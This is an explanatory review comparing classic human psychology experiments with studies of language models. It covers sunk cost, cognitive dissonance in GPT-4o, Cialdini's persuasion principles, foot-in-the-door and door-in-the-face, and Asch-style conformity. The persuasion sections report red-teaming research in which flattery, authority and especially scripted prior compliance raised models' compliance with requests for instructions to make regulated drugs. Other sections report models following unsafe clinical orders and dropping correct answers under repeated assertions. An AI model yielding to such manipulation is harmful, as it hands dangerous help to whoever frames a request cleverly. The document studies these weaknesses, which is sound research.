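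**Sunk cost.** People often stay with a failing project because of the money they have already spent on it. No version of the test produced this effect in gpt-oss-120B. The right answer was fairly easy to find, since the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective. Agents working on longer tasks may behave differently. Bose suggests that pride and anticipated regret, which contribute to the effect in humans, may have no counterpart in a model answering a short text question, but adds that this kind of experiment can't establish that.

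The absence of a sunk-cost effect also helps interpret the other results. The sunk-cost fallacy is standard textbook material, like conformity and framing. If the model produced the expected bias whenever a prompt named one, it should have produced this one too.

**Favouring one's own group.** The fifth test splits people into groups on a trivial basis, such as whether they prefer the painter Klee or Kandinsky, and has them share out points. People tend to give more to their own group. With no personality, gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 10% to 24% of trials. In the textbook version that named the study, it refused in 23.8% of trials with no personality, but in only about 2% with either personality. Naming the study increased refusals for the Klee and Kandinsky groups and reduced them for groups that were created by a coin toss and given nonsense names. Bose suggests that, for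 the groups with nonsense names, the study's name may have signalled that the task was harmless.

These refusals distort any measure of favouritism. Suppose a model would favour its own group in 50 of 100 trials and share equally in the other 50. If it refuses 20 of the trials in which it would have shown favouritism, 30 of the remaining 80 answers are biased, and the rate of bias appears to be 37.5% instead of 50%. If it refuses 20 of the fair trials instead, the rate appears to be 62.5%. In the trials it completed in the named versions, the model favoured its own group less than people do, but nobody can tell from those trials whether the refusals raised or lowered the figure. Bose nearly missed the problem, because the analysis program did not recognise the curly apostrophes in the refusals and at first counted these answers as unreadable output.

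The two tests that failed show other ways a human experiment can go wrong with models. One tested whether a favour makes the model more willing to agree to a demanding request. With or without the favour, the model agreed every time when it had the cooperative personality and almost never when it had the sceptical one, so the experiment measured only the effect of the personality.

The other test concerned false consensus, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. The test compares each participant's estimate with the share of participants who actually agree. Here all the participants were copies of one model and gave much the same answer, so agreement was unusually high. The model's estimates were 4 to 19 points too low, which looks like the reverse of the human bias but resulted from the choice of population. Testing a model for this bias would require comparing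 its estimates with the views of some outside group.

Four of PsyAgentBench's five usable tests ran only on gpt-oss-120B, so the differences between them may be peculiar to that model. Each test had only one textbook scenario and one invented scenario, so the larger framing effect on invented content could come from something particular to the invented scenario. The personality results are also hard to interpret. The sceptical personality eliminated conformity and reversed the framing effect, but it described someone comfortable disagreeing with others, which is close to an instruction not to conform.

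The experiment's name could also act as an instruction. A model might treat the word "conformity" in a prompt as a request to conform, without recognising Asch's study. The sunk-cost result suggests that a name alone isn't always enough to produce the effect, but this may not hold for conformity or framing. Bose proposes giving a task the wrong name, such as by describing a conformity test as a study of anchoring. A model that follows labels should then show anchoring, while one that recognises the task should still conform. Another useful test would leave out the name but keep other clues to the experiment. Until someone runs these tests, results from prompts that don't name the experiment are the better guide to ordinary use, since users rarely name one.

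### Cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. They often relieve it by changing the belief. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who, instead of quitting, doubts the evidence against smoking or thinks of a 90-year-old grandmother who chain-smokes. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view and afterwards move towards what they wrote. The theory predicts that they shift mainly when they believe they chose to write the essay, because an order from somebody else would explain why they argued against their own view.

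Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this on GPT-4o with essays about Vladimir Putin. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 positive essays, 50 negative ones and 50 control essays about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it they were moving on to an unrelated task, asked it not to rely on the essay, and had it rate Putin on four seven-point questions. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay.

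A second study, with 900 runs, tested whether having a choice mattered. Half of the prompts told GPT-4o to write either a positive or a negative essay. The others said it could choose freely, but added that the researchers already had more of one kind and would find the other more useful. The gap in ratings between positive and negative essays was 3.23 standard deviations without choice and 4.18 with it, although Lehr and colleagues had predicted that choice would make no difference to a machine.

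Human studies do not produce effects of that size, but much of the difference may come from measuring the effect in standard deviations. According to the Harvard Gazette, GPT-4o rated Putin's overall leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. That is a substantial but conceivable shift on a seven-point scale, and the small spread of one model's answers again inflates the figure in standard deviations.

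On the combined scale from the main analysis, the gap was 1.76 under orders and 2.32 with choice. About three-quarters of the shift therefore occurred without choice, where dissonance theory predicts little or none. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may have nothing to do with dissonance. A model that has just written praise may continue in the same tone.

They attribute the extra shift to something that works like a human sense of self, but they describe it as mimicry and say it does not indicate consciousness. To test whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice and then found them more persuasive, they had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

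Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, adding runs in which the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings shifted in those runs too. Dissonance is supposed to arise from a person's own actions, so it can't explain a shift that follows somebody else's essay. Cummins and colleagues also object that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt often affect a model's answers, and that these effects can be explained without assuming the model has a sense of self.

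This is strong evidence against dissonance as the cause of the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the free-choice study, which is the main evidence for the claim about a sense of self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence, and reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as human.

Even if the effect of choice is real, it has several possible explanations. Lehr and colleagues took the free-choice instruction from human research on dissonance, so GPT-4o may have learned the pattern of those experiments, even if its training data included none about Putin. The prompts also differed in more than choice, since one was a demand and the other was polite and explained what the researchers needed. GPT-4o might also have treated a request for praise as a sign of the user's own opinion and adjusted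 its ratings to agree. To prevent this, Lehr and colleagues asked for its "true perceptions", but such an instruction may not remove the tendency.

The free-choice prompts raised ratings of Putin slightly whatever the essay was about, which is another sign that their wording did something besides create a sense of choice. This rise partly explains why choice moved the ratings by 0.98 standard deviations after positive essays but only 0.25 after negative ones. A fairer test would use equally polite prompts with and without a choice, and replace Putin with an invented leader.

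## Persuasion and requests a model should refuse

The wish for consistency that leads people to change their beliefs can also lead them to agree to things. Someone who has said yes to a small request often finds it harder to refuse a larger one. Robert Cialdini calls this principle commitment. It is one of seven that he uses to explain why people comply with requests:

- Authority: people defer to experts and officials.
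- Commitment: people try to act in line with what they have already said or done.
- Liking: people say yes more readily to someone they like, and praise makes them like someone more.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people value something more when it is rare or about to run out.
- Social proof: people judge what is appropriate by what others like them do.
- Unity: people favour those who share an identity with them, such as relatives or compatriots.

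### The foot-in-the-door effect in people

The best-known evidence for commitment comes from a 1966 study by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. They asked women in California to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Only 22% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53% of women who had answered a few questions about soap several days earlier. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect.

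Later studies have found a much smaller effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the existing research and found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions, compared with about 0.32 in Freedman and Fraser's experiment. If about half of all participants agree to the large request, a correlation of 0.17 means the technique raises agreement by about 17 percentage points. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has obtained an effect of the original size again. In the paper's own replications of the 1966 experiment, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

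The effect can also depend on what is requested, who asks and when. Dillard and colleagues found that the request needs to be prosocial, such as one on behalf of a good cause. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second request and when. The technique worked except when the same person made the larger request immediately after the small one. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, also note that people can become resistant when the second request comes too soon. But Dillard and colleagues found no overall relation between the delay and the effect, so the evidence on timing is mixed.

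A chatbot user who moves straight from a mild request to a harmful one meets neither condition, because the topic is not prosocial and the same person makes both requests without a delay. Someone who took these conditions literally would expect a weak or even reversed effect on models.

### The preliminary study and the 2026 study

Meincke and colleagues' preliminary 2025 study tested all seven principles on GPT-4o mini, an older conversational model. Across 28,000 conversations, they asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. It complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. When the prompts used the commitment principle, it complied every time, compared with control rates of 18.8% for the insult and 0.7% for the drug. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, the average increase in compliance fell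 from 39 percentage points to 28.

In the study published in May 2026, Meincke and colleagues asked three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) for instructions to make regulated substances. They first ran a pilot to find substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, and then took one from each of six pharmacological categories. For each of seven principles, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a matched control of similar length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

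The pilot avoided ceiling and floor effects, but it kept requests that the models always refused out of the main study, so the study can't show whether persuasion would work on them. Because of this selection, the control rate of 35.3% also doesn't measure how often these models comply with dangerous requests in general.

Newer models often give part of an answer, so the researchers graded each reply as no compliance, partial compliance (missing essential details) or full compliance. Another language model did the grading. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that people checked 70 of the conversations, and that their grades had a good but imperfect correlation of about 0.73 with the model's. The overall rates count partial answers as compliance, so these answers may account for some of the rise from 35.3% to 51.3%.

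| Principle | Control | With persuasion | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |

Compliance rose by an average of about 16 points across the seven principles. Commitment raised it by 36 points, and the other six raised it by an average of about 12. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

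Nobody gave human participants the same test, so the size of the commitment effect can only be compared with results from other research. The effect converts to a correlation of about 0.38, more than twice the average that Dillard and colleagues found for the foot-in-the-door technique in people. Human research therefore predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and the conditions in that research gave little reason to expect such a strong effect in a chat about a harmful request.

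### Why the principles have no ranking

The size of each effect depended heavily on how Meincke and colleagues worded the principle. They therefore reject using the table to rank the principles, even though commitment had the largest effect and liking and reciprocity had the smallest.

The control column supports them. In every row, the models received requests for the same six substances without the persuasive element, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. This 38-point gap is larger than the effect of any principle, so features of the prompts unrelated to persuasion, such as setting or format, must have mattered a great deal.

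The ranking of the principles also changed between the two studies. Averaged over both kinds of request, authority raised compliance by about 65 percentage points in the preliminary study, second only to commitment. In the 2026 study it raised compliance by 10 points and ranked fourth. Both the models and the prompts had changed, so wording may not explain the whole difference. A principle's effect can also vary widely within one study. Unity raised compliance by 22 points on average, but Knowledge at Wharton reports that it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one of the six substances.

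Authority had an even smaller effect in a medical setting. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models about 10 million multiple-choice decisions in which someone had asked hospital staff to do something unsafe. Some prompts added one of six kinds of pressure based on Milgram's experiments. Without added pressure, the models chose an unsafe option in 14.3% of cases. An order from a superior raised this to 16.0%, the highest rate for any of the six.

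Psychology would suggest a larger effect of authority in a hospital. Meincke and colleagues cite a 1966 study in which nurses followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a doctor. In Omar and colleagues' study, a superior's order mattered far less than whether the case was real or invented. Without added pressure, models made unsafe choices about five times as often in cases based on real hospital records (44.4%) as in invented ones (8.8%). A short reminder to check or escalate unsafe instructions also had a larger effect than authority, reducing unsafe choices from 16.6% to 10.1% overall. The exact size of this reduction is uncertain because the overall rates are slightly higher than the rates reported for any single kind of pressure, which is impossible for a simple average.

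### Persuasion or a more legitimate request

Matched controls are hard to write for social cues, because many of them also carry information about the request. A technical question from an eminent scientist is more likely to have a harmless purpose than the same question from a stranger. A request also looks more ordinary if many people make it in their work. A model that complies more often in these cases may be responding to evidence about the user's purpose. This is still a weakness, since the user may have invented the evidence, but it differs from deferring to status or following a crowd.

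Some of the other prompts changed the apparent purpose much less. The reciprocity prompts varied how much effort the user had put into a favour, the liking prompts varied whether the user praised the model, and the scarcity prompts varied whether time was short. These three principles produced the smallest rises, 7 to 9 points. Authority, social proof and unity reveal more about the request or the person making it, and they produced rises of 10 to 22 points.

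This pattern is only suggestive because each principle was tested with one pair of prompts. It fits the idea that apparent legitimacy explains part of the larger effects. But legitimacy can't easily explain why praise or a bigger favour had any effect, so the small increases may be better evidence for the "parahuman" view than the large ones. A clearer test would vary status and purpose separately, for example by comparing a famous expert in an unrelated field with an unknown person who has an obvious professional reason to ask.

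### Commitment or precedent

Psychologists usually attribute the foot-in-the-door effect in people to a wish to be consistent, but they have also proposed other explanations. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) identifies six processes that can affect compliance. These include self-perception, in which people infer from having helped once that they are helpful, and reactance, in which they resist because they feel pushed. Burger argues that the result depends on how these processes combine, so there is no single human mechanism to look for in a model.

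For a model, there are also simpler explanations that don't require a wish for consistency. Its input includes the whole conversation so far, so if the assistant has just answered one question of a certain kind, the most likely continuation is another answer. Similarly, the record of earlier button presses may have kept models pressing in the Milgram-like experiment. The earlier answer may also suggest that the topic is permitted.

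*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) provides some support for the view that precedent affects whether models comply. Jordan describes the commitment condition in the 2026 study as "scripted prior compliance", meaning that the researchers supplied the earlier agreement. The condition still raised GPT-5 mini's compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%. Jordan also cites research in which many examples of an assistant complying made models comply more with harmful requests, while examples of refusals made attacks less successful.

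Researchers could separate the explanations by crediting the earlier answer to a different assistant. A wish to be consistent with one's own behaviour should then have no effect, while a precedent should still influence the reply. Cummins and colleagues ran a similar test for cognitive dissonance. They gave GPT-4o essays it had not written, and its ratings still shifted.

Another possible problem is that the commitment control was a direct request with no earlier exchange, so the persuasive conversation was longer. Jordan's results suggest that length alone would not explain the rise in compliance. When a harmless question came before the main request, all nine models tested complied less often, by 4 to 35 points. But those requests were for critical opinions, and models may react differently to requests for dangerous instructions.

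### Asking for too much first

Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face technique, the reverse of foot-in-the-door, in which someone makes a large request, gets a refusal and then asks for less. In the original 1975 experiment by Cialdini and others, it raised agreement from 16.7% to 50.0%. As with foot-in-the-door, the average effect in later studies is small. Feeley (2025), in *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, puts the correlation at 0.14 for what people say they will do and 0.08 for what they actually do.

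Jordan asked models to single out an institution for criticism in 60 questions, both directly and after the model had refused a more extreme version. After a refusal, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5 and by 14 to 26 points on three other Anthropic models. It fell by 16 to 23 points on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear change.

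Jordan's nine models included all three from the 2026 persuasion study, so the results bear on the claim that models are parahuman. In that study, all three models responded to each of Cialdini's seven principles in the human direction. In Jordan's, none of them showed a clear human-like response to the door-in-the-face technique, and Haiku 4.5 clearly responded in the opposite direction. The two results don't contradict each other, because Jordan's requests were different and much less dangerous. But they show that a tester can't assume a technique will work on a model just because related techniques did.

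In the 1975 experiment, compliance rose only when the second request was a concession from the first. All nine models matched this part of the human pattern, complying more often after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one. Compared with no earlier refusal, an unrelated refusal raised compliance in Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 but lowered it significantly in five other models.

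Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy implied by its previous turn. A model that has declined to present a ranking as objective fact can still give a modest opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write something harmful also covers a shorter version. The result would then be another case of precedent, set by the earlier refusal. In line with this, no model gained significantly when Jordan used refused requests from public tests. Most of those requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or code.

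Changing what the request asked for had a much larger effect on those refusals. Jordan rewrote 265 of the requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, and the models then answered 263 of them every time. The models had refused the originals only some of the time, and the originals came from the benign and controversial parts of the tests, so the result doesn't apply to clearly harmful requests. No theory of compliance in people distinguishes between asking for an explanation and asking for something usable.

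### When a model notices the tactic

Models in the 2026 study sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the user was using a tactic, such as trying to flatter them. Meincke and co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when this happens, and that they had to use subtler cues with newer models. People can also become harder to persuade once they recognise a tactic.

This striking resemblance could have several causes. Human writing contains many scenes of people seeing through flatterers, so a model could learn this reaction from the same text that taught it to respond to praise. Post-training may also teach models to watch for manipulation. The same kind of cue can raise or lower compliance depending on how obvious it is, so the model is doing more than reacting automatically to certain words. This doesn't show that the model resents being manipulated. It also doesn't prove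 that noticing the tactic caused the refusal, because a model that is about to refuse may be more likely to write down a reason.

The average rise of 16 points comes from prompts that the researchers had adapted to make the models less likely to notice the persuasion. Someone who used the same principles more openly might get a smaller rise or even a fall. Compliance can also fall when a model gives no sign of noticing the persuasion. None of the 5,400 replies in Jordan's door-in-the-face condition mentioned a persuasion tactic, although the visible replies may not reflect all of the models' reasoning.

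### How the researchers explain the effect

Meincke and colleagues attribute the effect to human text and human feedback. In their preliminary paper, they describe a textual pattern for each principle. They suggest, for example, that mentions of a gift often come shortly before somebody agrees to a request, and that advertisements pair deadlines with calls to act. These guesses are plausible, but the researchers did not count how often such patterns occur in training data. Their explanation could also fit the opposite results, because the text includes both people who yield to flattery and people who see through it.

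In Dolan's interview, Meincke and Shapiro said that a model is more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, but that citing a survey of AIs has no effect. The principle of social proof holds that people mainly follow others like themselves. If a model applied that rule to itself, other AIs should influence it more than people do. The reported result fits better with a model that has learned from text in which people follow other people.

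In the preliminary study, however, when Meincke and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that most other models had agreed to insult the user, its compliance rose from 90.4% to 95.8%. The rise was small, partly because the control rate was already high, but it was statistically significant. Reports about other AIs therefore influence at least some models.

Meincke and colleagues also argue that the susceptibility must lie deeper than explicit reasoning, because persuasion still worked on reasoning models. But they didn't run a version with reasoning switched off, so the study can't show whether reasoning reduced the effect.

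### Persuading a model that a false claim is true

The studies above all involve requests that a model might refuse, so their results could reflect weak safeguards more than a general response to persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) avoided this problem in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* by trying to talk six models out of correct answers to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a text was hateful. They used only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence. Each model read up to four rounds of persuasive messages supporting the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked the question again separately and recorded the model's choice.

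Many models changed right answers to wrong ones under persuasion. Their robustness score, which is 100% minus the share of questions on which this happened, averaged 43.5% for general facts and only 18.0% for medical questions. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, usually changed its answer in the first round. Larger models were not always more robust. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 49.3%, compared with 32.5% for the version ten times its size.

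Huang and colleagues then added tactics from research on human persuasion to the basic messages. The table shows robustness on the questions about hateful text, so a lower score means persuasion worked better.

| Model | Basic messages | Authority added | Politeness added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 80.8% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 3.9% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 4.7% | 13.2% |
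| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.1% | 56.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.6% | 12.0% | 43.1% |

Authority made the messages more persuasive for four of the six models, as would be expected with people, but much less persuasive for Mistral 7B. Politeness, which can lower people's resistance, made all six models harder to persuade. On factual and medical questions, its effect varied from model to model. The reversal may be partly due to GPT-4o rewriting the messages in a polite tone, since the softer wording could also have weakened the argument. Some of the controls for Cialdini's principles similarly changed more than the principle being tested.

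Huang and colleagues also asked the models to state how confident they were. This made the models change their answers sooner, even though being clear and certain about an opinion helps people resist persuasion. Training on examples of persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's robustness to 98.6% and Mistral 7B's from 35.7% to 79.3%, but the Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

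## Conformity to a majority

Huang and colleagues used arguments to change models' answers. People sometimes abandon a correct answer without hearing any argument, just because everyone else in the room gave a different one. This tendency resembles Cialdini's principle of social proof, but psychologists have mostly studied it with questions that have a right answer, so an experimenter can tell when following the group is a mistake.

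### Asch's experiment

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the line-matching experiment. Each group had seven to nine male college students, all but one of them Asch's helpers. The wrong lines differed from the correct one by at least three-quarters of an inch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the helpers all chose the same wrong line. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others' answers before giving his own.

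People who make these comparisons alone get fewer than 1% of them wrong. The 123 participants chose the majority's wrong line 36.8% of the time. Later studies found somewhat less conformity, averaging 25% across 44 close replications, according to *The power of social influence*. About a quarter of Asch's participants never gave in, while some followed the majority nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that accounts of the experiment tend to leave out how often people resisted.

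Asch also varied the number of people who opposed the participant:

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

One opponent had hardly any effect, three had nearly the full effect, and more than that added little. Unanimity mattered much more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave correct answers, participants made only a quarter as many errors. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenter chose a worse line than the majority. Some participants still went along with the majority when the lines differed by seven inches, although Asch had hoped to find a mistake so obvious that nobody would.

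In interviews afterwards, participants gave different reasons for yielding. Some had concluded "I am wrong, they are right". Others went along so as "not to spoil your results". Still others thought something was wrong with them and tried to hide it.

### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists usually sort these reasons into two kinds. Deutsch and Gerard defined them in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year as Asch's article. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence means conforming to what others expect, for example to avoid ridicule. Following a crowd out of a burning building is an example of informational influence, and laughing at the boss's joke without finding it funny is an example of normative influence. The two often occur together.

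To separate them, Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students and varied the social setting. In one version, participants sat face to face with three of the experimenters' helpers. In another, they sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and lights showed them what the others had supposedly chosen. A third version kept the partitions but told participants that they were a team and the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. In each version, the helpers or the lights gave a wrong answer 24 times.

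| Setting | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Behind partitions | 5.92 |
| Behind partitions, as a team | 12.47 |

Participants made fewer errors when the others could not see them and about twice as many when they belonged to a team, as one would expect if they cared about acceptance. But most of the errors persisted even when partitions hid the participants from each other. Deutsch and Gerard admit that some participants did not realise their answers were anonymous, so complete anonymity might have reduced the errors further. The team result could also partly reflect informational influence, because people may trust teammates more when everybody has a reason to be accurate.

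Participants who wrote down their own answer before seeing the others' made far fewer errors. Face to face, they averaged 1.67 errors when they left the paper unsigned and threw it away afterwards, and 2.52 when they signed it and handed it in.

Informational influence is easier to expect in a language model than normative influence, because the model only has to treat the answers in its prompt as evidence. Normative influence in people depends on wanting to belong. A model might imitate the resulting conformity, since human writing contains many examples of people going along with their colleagues. If it imitates people accurately, it should conform more when the group can see its answer than when nobody can.

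In 2025, Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang presented BenchForm at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and helped make conformity tests common for models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, describe it as a set of difficult reasoning questions that a model answers alongside other agents, under several patterns of interaction. BenchForm measures how often the model conforms and how often it stays independent. Larger majorities and longer interactions seemed to increase conformity, while asking the model to reflect seemed to reduce it. Bito and colleagues object that the other agents in such tests serve as sources of information because the questions have correct answers, so the results provide little evidence about normative influence.

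### Removing the speaker

Prompts in conformity tests usually introduce other participants and also show the model a wrong answer, often several times. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tried to find out how much each contributes to conformity.

Hu and Qu gave six open models multiple-choice questions from seven sets covering science, general knowledge and reasoning. After a model answered, they showed it its own answer followed by six lines that all asserted the same wrong option, and asked the question again. The wrong option was the incorrect one to which the model had assigned the highest probability. They always took the model's likeliest answer instead of sampling one at random, so any change between the two answers came from the added text. Between versions of the test, they changed only who appeared to be speaking. In the version without a speaker, each line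 stated only that the wrong option was correct.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

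The expert panel had the largest effect, but most of it did not depend on the experts. Subtracting the 10.3% of answers that changed on a plain re-ask gives the share of the panel's effect that remains without a speaker:

(66.5 − 10.3) / (79.4 − 10.3) = 56.2 / 69.1 ≈ 81%

Using the six neutral reminders as the baseline gives 78%, so about four-fifths of the effect remains either way. Attributing the lines to numbered people made them less persuasive than giving them no speaker.

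The effect did not depend on exact repetition or on the letters of the options. When Hu and Qu reworded each line, the models still abandoned 65.9% of their correct answers. When they hid the options in a check on two of the models, the rate was 75.4% for lines with no speaker, and attributing the lines to the expert panel added only 2.1 points. But the rate fell to 15.2% when the lines asserted an option that did not exist, so the models were responding to a possible answer and not just to any text that looked like one.

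A speakerless line may still have an implied speaker, since somebody wrote the prompt. A model trained to be helpful might take an unattributed statement as coming from the user, or as something like an answer key. Attributing the statement to "Person 3" would then make it a stranger's opinion rather than a fact, which could explain why numbered people were less persuasive. Hu and Qu partly addressed this by presenting the same wrong answer as the contents of a document. The rate was 80.4% for a retrieved reference, 74.8% for an unknown webpage and 67.7% for a corrupted log. These sources involve no conversational partner, yet the reference was about as persuasive as the panel of experts.

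Hu and Qu did not test people on the version without speakers. A student who found "The answer is B" printed six times in an exam paper might well choose B, too. Hu and Qu's result is therefore weak evidence that models differ from people, but much stronger evidence against the common practice of attributing the whole change in a model's answers to social pressure.

### Whether the models are weighing evidence

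Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated answer as evidence, and that its source affects how much weight they give it. If so, most of the effect would be informational in Deutsch and Gerard's terms. One of their tests, run on two of the six models, supports this. They kept six identical lines and changed only a short description of where they came from. When the source was a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference, the models abandoned between 85% and 99% of their correct answers. When the prompt described the lines as coming from an unrelated random string, the rate fell to 52.0%.

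But 52.0% is still high for a random string, and 67.7% is high for a corrupted log. Anyone weighing evidence sensibly would give either source almost no weight. The models seem to consider the source but discount bad sources far too little.

The effect of the number of lines is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Hu and Qu propose, as a working hypothesis, that models treat repeated assertions as accumulating independent evidence. If so, six copies of a line should sway a model more than one. But in a separate test on the same two models, a single line with no speaker led them to abandon 91.6% of correct answers, while six copies led them to abandon only 74.7%. Hu and Qu think a single line may look like a helpful hint and many copies may start to look like interference.

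With different named speakers, the rate did rise with the number of speakers, from 51.3% for one to 62.7% for six. People in Asch's experiments also conformed more as the majority grew, but one opponent had only about a tenth of the effect of six. This difference in the first speaker's effect is more informative than the models' higher overall rates, which aren't surprising because the questions were harder than comparing lines.

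When all six speakerless lines gave the correct answer, the models still abandoned a correct answer 25.7% of the time, more often than when they were asked to double-check. Neither conformity nor evidence explains this result. Almost any extra text apparently makes these models more likely to change their answers, and some of the 66.5% is probably due to this instability. The lines also influenced which answers the models chose, since six correct lines led them to correct 63.1% of their initial mistakes.

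Theories of human conformity also predict that people are easier to sway when they are unsure of their answer. Hu and Qu found a modest effect of this kind in language models. On questions where a model had given its answer a probability below 90%, it switched to a wrong answer 77.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% overall. But even when a model had given its answer a probability above 99%, the lines with no speaker changed it in 52% to 70% of cases. After switching, the models gave their new wrong answer an average probability of 92%.

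Answering first didn't do much to stop the models from conforming, either. Deutsch and Gerard's participants rarely yielded once they had written down their own judgement, but Hu and Qu's models abandoned their first answer most of the time, even though it was still in their context. Hu and Qu didn't test a version without the first answer, so it may have helped a little.

All six models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Hu and Qu needed the probability a model assigns to each option, which companies often do not make available for their largest models. Within the Qwen family, the larger models were more susceptible, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. But a trend across three small models is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

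### Conformity in frontier models

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six of the most advanced models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had the models fill in a missing word, which resembles what models learn to do in pretraining, because they wanted a task as natural for a model as comparing lines is for a person.

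Each model first filled in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. Any word that a model wrote at least five times counted as one of its preferred words. Another model suggested words that fitted the blank but that the tested model had never written. Some were close in meaning to the tested model's favourite word, some were partly similar and some were far from it.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou then turned the sentences into multiple-choice questions. Each had four options, namely two words they wanted to compare and two fillers. In the alone phase, the model answered each question 100 times with no information about other people. In the group phase, the prompt listed the answers of one, two, five or ten invented participants. They all chose whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often alone. The conformity shift is the difference between the phases:

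shift = share choosing the group's word in the group phase − share choosing it alone

For example, if a model chose a word 20% of the time alone and 69% of the time after seeing the group's answers, the shift would be 49 percentage points. The next table shows the average shifts when the model chose between the group's word and its own favourite.

| The group's word | Shift with ten participants |
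|---|---|
| Another word the model preferred | 49 points |
| A word it had not written, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it had not written, partly similar | 24 points |
| A word it had not written, far in meaning | 0 points |

All six models conformed. With ten participants, the shift for preferred words ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

This agrees with the prediction from human psychology that people are easier to influence when they are uncertain. A model that fills the same blank with different words on different occasions has no settled answer, and a group can affect which word it chooses. This may not be a failure. Several words may suit the sentence, and a person who chose one of them because ten others had done so would not be making a mistake.

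The frontier models resisted an implausible majority better on this task than Asch's participants did on theirs. The models almost never followed the group towards a word far in meaning, whereas some of Asch's participants accepted a line that was wrong by seven inches. Hu and Qu's small models, by contrast, abandoned 60.7% of correct answers even when the six lines asserted a wrong option picked at random instead of the model's second choice. The difference could come from the models' size or from the task, because picking words that suit a sentence is probably what language models do best. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

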